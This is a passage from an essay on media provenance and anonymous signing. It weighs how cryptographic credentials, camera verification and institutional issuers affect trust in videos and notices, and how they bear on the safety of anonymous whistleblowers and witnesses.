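One drawback of anonymous signing is that the signer may lose nothing by signing a fake, whereas a known publisher would risk its reputation. Kaye and Dixon quote an engineer at an image-management company who considers identity and reputation among the most powerful tools of an organisation that publishes verifiable facts. C2PA notes that a credential from someone viewers do not know may be of no use to them.

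Verifying the camera that recorded a video does not fully substitute for knowing who released it. *Semantic Non-Assembly* acknowledges that a staged scene would pass its checks if a registered, unmodified camera recorded it. A company could pay actors to stage an assault, film it with such a camera and release the video anonymously.

Another organisation can supply some of the missing accountability. Suppose the press freedom organisation compares the filmmaker's clip with other footage, speaks to workers who were there and publishes the clip under its own name. The organisation is then the issuer, and viewers can hold it responsible if the clip proves misleading. The filmmaker is its source and can stay anonymous to the public. If the organisation knows her name, she has to trust it to keep her name secret.

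A health ministry has much less reason to be anonymous. It asks people to get vaccinated or share medical information, and they comply largely because the request comes from the ministry. Without its name, they could not tell a genuine request from an impostor's. The ministry can sign a poster as an institution without exposing the designer who made it.

People can partly check a video of abuse without knowing who filmed it. Investigators can match the buildings in the video to a map, compare it with other recordings and look for injuries. Naming the witness who filmed it might make the video more convincing, but it could also lead to the witness's arrest or death.

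The same person can need to issue one message officially and another anonymously. A ministry employee who sends out vaccination notices should do so in the ministry's name. If that employee secretly records a colleague taking a bribe, proof that a ministry employee made the recording, without revealing which one, would make it more credible. But if the recording came from an office of six people, the ministry would have only five people to question besides the colleague who took the bribe.
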